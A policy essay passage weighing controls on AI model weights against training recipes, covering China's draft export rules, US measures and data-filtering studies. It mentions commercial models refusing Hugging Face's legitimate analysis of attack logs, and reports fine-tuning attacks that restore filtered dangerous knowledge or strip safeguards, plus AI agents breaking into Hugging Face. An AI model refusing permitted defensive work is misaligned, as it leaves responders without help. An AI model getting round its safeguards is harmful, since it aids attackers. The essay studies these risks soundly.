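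A developer can avoid the size test more easily because it chooses how many weights its model has. It could train a model with 1.9 trillion weights and accept a small loss of quality. The top-ten test would catch some of these models, but it is vague. ChinaTalk notes that models can be ranked by general performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety or training efficiency, and that the draft names no organisation to do the ranking. A small, cheap model could qualify just because many people use it.

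A top-ten test is also an odd safeguard against dangerous abilities. A model that can help someone break into a power station does not become safer when ten others overtake it, yet under this test alone its developer could then export it freely. The test is better suited to protecting a commercial lead, which shrinks as competitors catch up. The ministry cites national security as the reason for the AI controls, but in ChinaTalk's view the entries on large models are mainly about intellectual property, and the top-ten test supports that interpretation.

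### Services, published technology and automatic licences

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reprinted the Commerce Ministry's answers to questions about the draft. The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. If a large model meets one of the thresholds, its treatment depends on how the developer supplies it.

| How the developer supplies the model | Treatment under the draft |
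|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | No licence |
| Small version that runs on a customer's device | No licence |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Weights or other core technology delivered to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence possible |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | No licence |

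The exclusion for services follows from the ministry's test, because an API customer gets the model's abilities without the means to run or change it independently. The exclusion for small on-device versions follows less clearly, because a phone outside China that runs a compressed model holds a set of its weights. The ministry has not said how small a version has to be to qualify, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the label "on-device".

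Open-weight developers would still need a licence to upload a model's weights for the first time, but the ministry says they will be able to release almost as soon as they apply. Once the weights are public, the control no longer applies to them. By contrast, the US exempts published information, so developers there usually don't need permission before posting weights.

An automatic licence puts little burden on a developer as long as officials grant every application. But it gives officials a record of each release and a procedure they could later slow down or tighten without a new law. The ministry proposes automatic licences only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one to publish a model trained on core data.

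The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need the technology for joint work on training, sharing technology and setting rules. Like the US rule's exception for allies, this would favour partner countries, though the ministry has given few details.

### The registration duty already in force

The licensing rules are a draft, but one part of Announcement 48 has bound exporters since 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, they must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list. This includes exports that were under way but unfinished on that date. A company has to register if it:

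- transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- authorises someone abroad to use technology that is in China, for instance by licensing model weights
- comes under foreign ownership or control, together with its technology
- does anything else that the ministry specifies

ChinaTalk links the third trigger to Manus, a Chinese agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. The new trigger lets the ministry learn about similar sales in advance.

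The stated purpose of registration is to tell the government what companies want to export and to reduce risks before the government issues the final rules. It is not an application for permission. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement.

It is less clear whether posting weights for anyone to download counts as authorising foreign use. The registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote the article to rebut fears of an AI export ban, so it had a reason to pick companies that had no trouble. The article is still evidence that developers are registering open releases and that the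 government let at least two of them go ahead.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by the end of November. In an article posted on 20 November, Akin said the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was unsettled. Developers have a reason to publish large models before the catalogue is final, because technology already public would be exempt.

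On 30 November the Commerce Ministry announced separate controls on humanoid robots, effective 29 December. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that exporters will need licences for some finished robots and for related software and technology. The AI draft is narrower in this respect since, according to the ministry, products made with the listed technologies remain free to export.

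### The three measures compared

| | AI Diffusion Rule | June 2026 order | Announcement 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with at least 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 10^26 operations, 2 trillion weights or global top ten, plus tests for training data |
| Unpublished weights | Licence, with an exception for allies | Licence | Licence |
| New open-weight release | No licence | Not addressed | Automatic licence possible |
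| Means to reproduce | Chips controlled, training methods not | Not addressed | Source code, checkpoints, architecture and training methods need a licence |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| Status at the end of November 2026 | Unenforced since May 2025 | Withdrawn by early July 2026 | Draft, with registration in force |

The two governments probably disagree about access because the United States was worried about attackers and China about competitors. The American order was a response to possible cyberattacks, and an attacker only needs to use the model. China's entries on large models are mostly a defence against foreign competitors, who learn little from a few replies but could save months with the training code. Chinese companies also earn money from foreign API customers, so controlling access would have hurt the industry that the draft is meant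 to protect.

Free speech does not fully explain why the United States left training methods out of 4E091. Concerns about free speech apply to published papers and code, but the Bureau of Industry and Security routinely controls unpublished technology for making chips and could have controlled private transfers of training code in the same way. Perhaps officials thought that foreign developers could work out the methods themselves, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, and that chips were harder to replace.

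China's government has less reason to make that bet. It cannot cut off American developers' supply of chips, and its own companies are short of them. It can, however, withhold the engineering that lets those companies train competitive models with less computing power. The draft would restrict private transfers of that engineering, but the automatic licences would let the same companies keep publishing much of it.

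### American proposals against Chinese open-weight models

A country's export controls are of little use against weights that come in from abroad. Since July 2026, the Trump administration has considered other ways to discourage Americans from using Chinese models.

That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. By mid-October it had not put any of them on the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The list is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods and technology. Listing a company would make it harder for it to buy chips, but would not stop Americans from downloading its weights. Treasury sanctions could go further,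 because they can bar Americans from dealing with a company at all, though a free download might still be exempt as informational material.

The newest proposal would require US companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed it, three people told Reuters, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hope publicity would discourage companies from using Chinese models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. In mid-November it was unclear whether the proposal had much support in the administration.

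Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models, and that the few Chinese ones it uses are open-source and run only through approved US providers, which keep its data separate. This is a good answer to the fear that customer records will end up in China, because running downloaded weights on American servers sends no data to Alibaba.

It doesn't address Washington's other worry, that American companies will come to depend on Chinese developers. Published weights limit that risk too, since Alibaba cannot take back a model that Airbnb already uses. But if Alibaba stopped publishing, Airbnb would need a different supplier for its next model, and Announcement 48 might give the Chinese government some influence over that decision by Alibaba.

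Since April, two House committee chairmen have been investigating the use of Chinese AI by American companies, including Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quotes an industry analyst who thinks the plan to expose these firms has more to do with domestic politics than with the AI industry's needs. It also reports that Chinese models took the top four places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the month to mid-November. Most OpenRouter customers compare prices, so its rankings probably overstate how much American companies use Chinese models.

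Anthropic has tried to make distillation harder without waiting for the government. In October it stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a change Zhou describes as a way to limit the extraction of Claude's reasoning.

The administration's firmest action so far concerns computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on sales of AI chips to data centres abroad that rent them to others. It restricts sales to such data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The aim is to limit Chinese companies' remote use of US chips to train models (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*). Some of those companies have rented chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.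 China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published its weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Access to rented chips is a plausible one. Losing it would make it harder for a Chinese developer to train its next open-weight model, although Americans could still run and fine-tune the models it had already released.

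## What AI developers publish and what they withhold

US and Chinese law leave most decisions about publishing AI models to the companies and research groups that train them. Most releases follow one of four patterns, none of which includes chips or experienced staff.

| What the developer publishes | Recent example | What the release leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, without training data or training code | Tencent's Hy4 preview, August 2026 | Most of the training recipe |
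| Weights and a detailed paper on methods | Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | Training data and much of the training code |
| Weights, data, code and methods | Ai2's Olmo 3, November 2025 | Very little |
| Neither weights nor methods | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Nearly everything |

Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* page announces two sets of weights, one in a compact 8-bit format, but no data or training code. Moonshot released more. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), it published the weights with a technical report, fast routines for part of the model's calculations, software that helps the chips exchange data, and tools for running agents at scale. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. If so, a competitor could learn something valuable from the report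 without running the model.

Customers can use Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's services. Alibaba has disclosed that the model has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 71 billion of them per token, but it had published neither a technical report nor a model card when TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) described the launch.

### The reasons developers give

Developers often explain why they withhold weights but seldom why they withhold data. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to describe the model's size, data or training method. It is hard to tell how much each reason matters, because anything a company withholds for safety is also hidden from its competitors.

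Safety reasons are more convincing when a developer tests for the danger. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others people could already use. This is a judgement about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

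Copyright is probably a major reason developers withhold training data, though most of the evidence is indirect. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes its models and data, wrote in 2025 that researchers at some companies said lawsuits had stopped them from publishing their work on data. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that fears a similar suit has little reason to publish a list of its sources.

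Groups that publish everything usually give scientific reasons, as Ai2 does. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) released models trained with and without certain data so that other researchers could study how leaving out that data changed the models.

Observers mostly have to infer why Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that publication attracts investors and talented staff. He adds that a company short of chips struggles to serve many users while also training its next model. Publishing the weights shifts some of the work of serving users to other people's hardware.

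### Releases that split the package

Some developers publish their methods more freely than their weights. Google DeepMind described its protein-structure program AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, but at first withheld both the code and the weights. After scientists protested that they could not check the work, the company released the code for running the model that November. It gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them, and only for non-commercial use.

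Restricting the weights did not keep others from building similar models for long. The same month, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which it reported to be about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. The team published the weights and training code under a licence that allows commercial use. It drew on a large public database of protein structures and on DeepMind's detailed paper, which, for this kind of model, disclosed much of what the licence on the weights protected.

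Other projects restrict only a sensitive dataset. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, their training data and the code for filtering it, so anyone can run and study the models. But they relied on a collection of 24,453 biology documents, and its owners let people get the whole collection in one download only if they register and their application is approved.

### Removing dangerous material before training

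A developer that wants to publish weights can first remove dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained this way still lacks the dangerous knowledge after someone tries to add it through further training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how much text about dual-use biology the team had removed.

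The filter worked in stages:

1. An open-weight model from Meta listed key terms from the restricted biology documents.
2. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. More than 90% of documents passed and needed no further review.
3. In the milder version of the filter, a small classifier reread flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back.

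The strict version removed everything the program flagged, about 8% of the documents for the main stage of training and 9% of those for the last stage. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model, so the extra computation is not much of an obstacle to filtering.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

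Next, the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the restricted biology documents for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the full attack much better than models with such safeguards. The effect of filtering also survived fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, which quickly disabled the main alternative safeguard.

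The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous information well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced their ability to use such passages. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. They also added deliberately false biology to the training data, which often raised the filtered models' test scores instead of lowering them.

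These results are encouraging, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at the earlier rate of $3 per chip-hour. A determined group could spend far more. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took out about 42 billion tokens in the main stage, nearly 140 times as much text as the attack used. By the usual formula for training compute, it would cost about $4,000 to train the model on all of that text and about $48,000 to train an unfiltered copy from scratch.

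Publishing the means to reproduce a filtered model can weaken the filter. The unfiltered dataset contains the text the filter removed, and the training code makes it easier to train the model on that text. An attacker could also run the filter on a public web archive and keep the documents it rejects. O'Brien and colleagues could publish all of this fairly safely because their tests use a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A developer filtering out truly dangerous material would have good reason to publish the weights but keep the list of exclusions private.

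But secrecy makes a filter hard to check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they removed it or how they tested the result. An outside evaluator could inspect the filter privately, without the developer publishing a guide to the removed material.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

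The Arc Institute, a US research nonprofit, and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion weights, in February 2025. The model learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence from more than 9 trillion letters of DNA. The developers published the weights, the training code and the dataset. Both the training data and the published dataset exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

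In the developers' tests, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses and the effects of mutations in their proteins, which at first suggested that the exclusion had worked. But the missing genomes were available from public databases, so the exclusion's effectiveness depended on how hard it would be to train the model on them later.

Black and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also identify, to a limited extent, mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 evade the immune system, although that virus was not in the fine-tuning data. On this task it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score is too low to be of much practical use to an attacker, but it shows that fine-tuning restored some of what the developers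 had tried to leave out.

Another 2025 study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, reached a similar conclusion. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge. The researchers also found signs of it in the original model by training a simple classifier on its internal values. In *GeneBreaker*, a third group got Evo 2 to produce sequences closely resembling those of known human viruses without changing the model's weights. They prompted it with related but harmless sequences and used another program to steer its output.

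Evo 2's exclusion may have been easier to get around than the *Deep Ignorance* filter because viruses share many patterns with the genomes in Evo 2's training data. A model that has learned how genes work in general has less to learn about a new virus than a language model has to learn about a subject missing from its training data. The comparison is tentative because the studies measured different things. Both results suggest that developers should test an exclusion by fine-tuning the model on the missing data before they publish the weights.

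### What changed in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several Chinese developers began to limit the hacking abilities of their new models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. The company had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

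The filtered version kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered version's score, while O'Brien and colleagues reduced biology scores to near chance. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but programming skill may explain the gap. A model can find and exploit a software flaw largely by being good at programming, and Moonshot deliberately kept the model's general coding skills. Removing text about hacking leaves most of those skills in place.

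Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is another test of marginal risk, which compares a new model with the strongest existing ones, including closed models. But K3.1 Pro outscored Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, so publishing K3.1 Pro's weights would give people a better hacking model than they could previously download from Moonshot.

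The gap between the closed and open frontiers was large. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in July 2026 British and American government evaluators had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The model reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. A developer could publish a much more capable model than Kimi K3 and still be behind the closed frontier.

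Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it launched on 4 November. It filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. It kept material on finding and fixing software flaws. Defence and attack are hard to separate, because finding a flaw is also the first step towards exploiting it.

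Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. According to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company planned to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests. But anyone could already download the August preview. If the preview was less thoroughly filtered than the November version, people who wanted the abilities missing from the later version could start from the preview.

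Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing the weights. It promised smaller open-weight models in the same series, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It filtered offensive cyber material out of the training data, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*.

This was partly a return to Alibaba's long-standing practice of offering its largest "Max" models only as a service while publishing the weights of smaller ones. Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* identifies Qwen3.8, whose weights Alibaba published on 13 August 2026, as the first Max model that people could download. Three months later, Alibaba released Qwen3.8's successor without publishing its weights.

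Journalists Ding and Anderson connect these changes to China's draft export controls, set out in Announcement 48 in October. The timing fits, and Qwen4-Max exceeds the draft's limit of 2 trillion weights. But Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold weights, because other companies can use published weights to host the model and compete for the same customers. Attacks also put the developers under pressure. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

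These decisions limit what people can do with a model's weights, but they have little effect on which training methods a developer publishes. Moonshot could filter K3.1 Pro's training data and still publish a paper describing a more efficient architecture, which another developer could use to train a model on unfiltered data.

### What public norms ask for

The EU AI Act places lighter duties on developers of some open models. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer does not have to publish the training data or code. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate commercial licence for some purposes. Mistral Large 4 would probably not qualify, because companies that offer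 it as a service need a separate agreement.

Developers normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, including information on training methods, data and computing power. The exemption removes this duty, so a developer that qualifies by publishing its model's weights can avoid explaining how it made them.

The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary can help a publisher find out whether a developer used its work, but it doesn't contain nearly enough information to rebuild the dataset.

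The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5 is below this threshold, but the largest Chinese models are at about twice the threshold. The developers of these larger models must document their training and assess the risks even if they publish the weights. The EU treats this information about training as a safeguard, but regulators can examine it in private. The EU neither requires nor forbids publication of a full training recipe.

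US policy has mostly favoured openness. In its 2024 report, NTIA recommended against restricting published weights for the time being. It wanted officials to collect evidence about the risks, judge whether the risks warranted action, and be ready to impose restrictions if they did. President Biden's executive order had asked NTIA about weights, so the recommendation did not set a separate rule for training data or code.

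President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the government had built much of the monitoring system that NTIA proposed. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. It also called for giving American researchers more access to private companies' computing power, data and software. The plan therefore treats much of the means to reproduce a model as something to share, at least within the United States, rather than as a hazard.

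*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, takes a more cautious view. It proposes that the terms of a release depend on how safe the developer can show the model to be. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it has checked, as medical databases do with genetic records. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they cannot access the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model.

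Verified access has failed before. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. A sandbox is safer because users never get a copy of the weights, but it rules out research that needs unrestricted access to them. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that both options need continuing investment and monitoring, which a small developer might not be able to afford.

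Theirs is the only one of these three approaches that clearly treats the means to reproduce a model as a hazard. They argue that publishing training data and code along with the weights "expands the attack surface" because it makes retraining and repurposing the model easier. They recognise that full openness also helps scientists replicate results. They do not measure how much danger each item adds, and they ask funders to support research on that question.

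The *Deep Ignorance* experiments give developers a reason to withhold data they deliberately removed from training. Publishing it beside the filtered weights is dangerous because an attacker can use it to train the missing knowledge back in. A developer could restrict that data to verified users and publish the rest of the recipe. The data could leak as easily as Llama's weights did, but whoever obtained it would still have to pay for the training.

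## Arguments over which release deserves the stricter rule

Most of the public debate is about whether developers should publish weights at all, and few people have compared weights directly with training recipes. But the arguments about open weights, secret research and export control support three positions: weights deserve the stricter rule, the means to reproduce them deserve it, or it depends on the model and the recipient.

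### The case for stricter rules on weights

This position needs four premises:

1. Published weights work straight away.
2. Most people who would misuse a model cannot train one.
3. Nobody can take published weights back.
4. Training methods spread whatever the rules are, and publishing them helps science.

Özcan and colleagues hold the first and third premises. They point out that developers cannot recall weights and that users can get around built-in safeguards. An obvious objection to the first premise is that large models need expensive hardware, but this barrier protects people only from the largest models. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At $3 per chip-hour, that is $192 an hour. But the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single 80 GB chip, and the smaller one needs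 only 16 GB of memory.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, raises another objection, that withholding weights does not keep a model's safeguards intact. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Hosted models do have this weakness, but the company that runs one can still fix it, which it cannot do for downloaded copies.

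The second premise has wide support, even from people who favour openness. An essay in Just Security argues for American open models partly because most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model from scratch. A gang of fraudsters almost certainly couldn't either. The main exceptions are intelligence agencies and the best-funded criminal organisations. Commey observes that such groups may also steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. A rule on weights does little to stop them, so its supporters should defend it by its effect on everyone else.

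Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that published weights are dangerous but argues for waiting before banning them, because governments are bad at preparing for disasters and quick to react afterwards. The first serious AI-assisted crime wave would probably bring a ban long before society collapsed. The essay puts the best closed models about six months ahead of open ones, which gives people some time to prepare. It adds that bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and AI will make them slightly more effective before making them vastly more effective.

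The essay acknowledges a problem with this plan. Bioterrorism is so rare that there may be no attack between the first small improvement and a very large one, so governments would get no warning. The third premise raises another problem, because a ban after the first disaster would stop later releases but leave the model that caused it on thousands of computers. That might be tolerable for hacking, because companies can fix their software, but it is much harder to accept for biological weapons.

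Good evidence supports the fourth premise for methods that work at small scale. The DAPO team took about two months to find and publish what DeepSeek had left out of its reasoning paper. Commey cites a 2020 paper on publishing AI research, in which Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place. For most training methods, attackers capable of using them would probably get the knowledge anyway.

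A rule on weights would also be easier to defend in an American court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

### Marginal risk and other developers' models

Someone who wants to publish a model can reply that similar weights are already available. This is an argument about marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

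The second term includes whatever people can do with other models. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the difference is close to zero.

Good substitutes exist. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier. An American developer that published a model at that level would have given attackers little they didn't already have, whereas publishing the best closed model of the day would have given them about six months of progress at once.

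Open models can also be cheaper to use. Commey reports estimates from the UK AI Security Institute that a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices cover only the model. A criminal would still have to find a victim, get access to its systems and pay people to run the attack.

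Marginal risk is a poor guide to a series of releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model slightly better than the last. Each can truthfully say its model adds little risk, and a regulator who assesses the models separately would approve all ten, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. The regulator could set a fixed limit on dangerous abilities instead, but if only one country adopts the limit, developers elsewhere can publish models above it.

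The risk can also change while the model stays the same. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads China's draft export controls as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. If it did, an American developer could no longer assume that its weights would soon have a Chinese equivalent, and publishing them would add more risk than before.

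The formula should also count the harm that defenders prevent. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. According to Commey, the commercial models they first tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

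This is the best practical case for open weights in a security emergency, although nobody knows how often closed models refuse such work or how long it would take to get permission. It is weaker support for unrestricted publication, because either of two alternatives Commey suggests would have helped Hugging Face without giving attackers the same model. One is a vetted private copy that an emergency team keeps on its own servers. The other is a special mode of a hosted service for responders whose identity the provider has checked.

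### The case for stricter rules on the means to reproduce

Astral Codex Ten makes this case in passing. Its author objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with an open model then "could be their own frontier lab", which he finds scarier than today, when people can use a published model but not improve on it.

The first premise behind this view is that a fixed model's abilities stay roughly the same while other developers move ahead, so the harm from publishing it is limited in time. The model does lose commercial value, but whether it also becomes less dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Software companies can fix the flaws that an old model can find, so it gradually becomes less useful to hackers, at least against organisations that install updates. A model that can help someone grow a dangerous virus does not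 become less dangerous in this way, because a vaccine takes months or years to develop and protects against only a few diseases.

The second premise is that someone who can produce models can make successors without a supplier. Governments guard missile plants out of the same concern. Gomes, who favours open weights, agrees that a country able to run another country's model cheaply has not gained the ability to train its own. Sharma (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, comparing China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy. In Sharma's account, the supplier gives away the weights, sells the products around them and keeps the customer dependent. A government that wants this kind of influence has good reason to publish weights and protect recipes.

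Cursor's work with Kimi K2.5 is the strongest evidence against drawing the line there. Cursor improved the model using several times the compute that went into the original, so the claim that people can use open weights but not improve on them is wrong. Building on open weights is also common. According to National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen models are the starting point for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

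Supporters of the second premise can still reply that a derivative model keeps its parent's architecture. This is fair, but it shows only that weights provide part of what a recipe provides. A government that allowed the release of weights but restricted recipes would give away some of the production capability it meant to protect.

The third premise concerns rivals who have enough chips but don't know how to use them well. China's draft controls seem to assume that foreign competitors could learn from Chinese training methods. Mark and Scher examine the much stricter option of the US government classifying AI research. Their precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons. They expect that classification would be a prior restraint, so it would need an unusually strong justification.

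The main objection to this premise is that rivals can discover the methods independently. DeepSeek's reasoning model followed OpenAI's by only four months. If secrecy delays a capable rival by a few months, it does little to reduce a danger that will last for years, though that delay could matter a great deal to a company or government in a close race.

The delay may be longer for the largest training runs. Meta, for example, struggled with Llama 4 despite having plenty of chips. But the know-how for such runs is mostly in the heads of the people who have done them, so a rule on publication would not cover it. A government that wants to keep this knowledge from a rival would do better to control private consulting and staff visits, as the US arms rules do for help with weapons.

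A strict rule on recipes would also make models harder to check, because fewer outsiders could examine the data and code. Letting approved experts inspect them privately would partly address this objection, but it would lose the help of people nobody thought to approve, such as the DAPO team.

### When the ranking depends on the recipient

People who argue for guarding weights have a small criminal group in mind, while people who argue for guarding recipes are thinking of a well-funded rival. Both can be right about their own case. The third position is that a regulator should ask how capable the model is, who would receive it and what that recipient lacks.

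Another essay in Just Security recommends a version of this, judging open models one at a time. It argues that general export controls would make developers check every user's identity, which would end open access without preventing domestic misuse. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban on open models but wants their developers, like those of closed models, to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

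Judging by recipient is difficult mainly because someone who publishes a file cannot choose who downloads it. A developer may conclude that a recipe would mostly help friendly universities, but hostile states will get it on the same day. The method therefore can't produce a separate rule for each recipient of a public release, though it can help a regulator work out which recipients would cause most of the harm and whether a limited release would exclude them.

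Case-by-case decisions also give officials wide discretion, as Anthropic found when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 without public criteria. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) would put more responsibility on the firms that provide access to models. These firms can watch for misuse by their customers, but not by people who run a model on their own servers.

### Three recipients

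Suppose a developer has trained a model like Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion weights and a final training run that cost $12 million. The developer can publish the weights, the complete means to reproduce the model, or both. The three budgets below are illustrative, and each recipient spends its whole budget on renting H100 chips at $3 an hour. Salaries, electricity and failed runs would add to the cost.

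- A criminal group with $50,000 can rent one eight-chip server for about 87 days. That is 0.4% of the computing power used for the final training run.
- A firm with $5 million gets about 42% of the computing power of that run.
- A state with $1 billion could repeat the run about 80 times.

| Recipient | Weights only | Means only | Both | Which single release helps more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group, $50,000 | Can run the model for weeks and cheaply remove its safeguards | Cannot train the model, and gains almost nothing | Little more than with the weights | Weights, by a wide margin |
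| Firm, $5 million | Can use the model at once and retrain it substantially | Can train a smaller model, but not this one yet | Can retrain the large model with its original data and avoid known mistakes | Weights for now, though the gap is narrower |
| State, $1 billion | Can use and heavily adapt the model, but must work out how to build its successor | Can train the model, then larger ones | Can use the model while training its successor | Means, if it has capable engineers |

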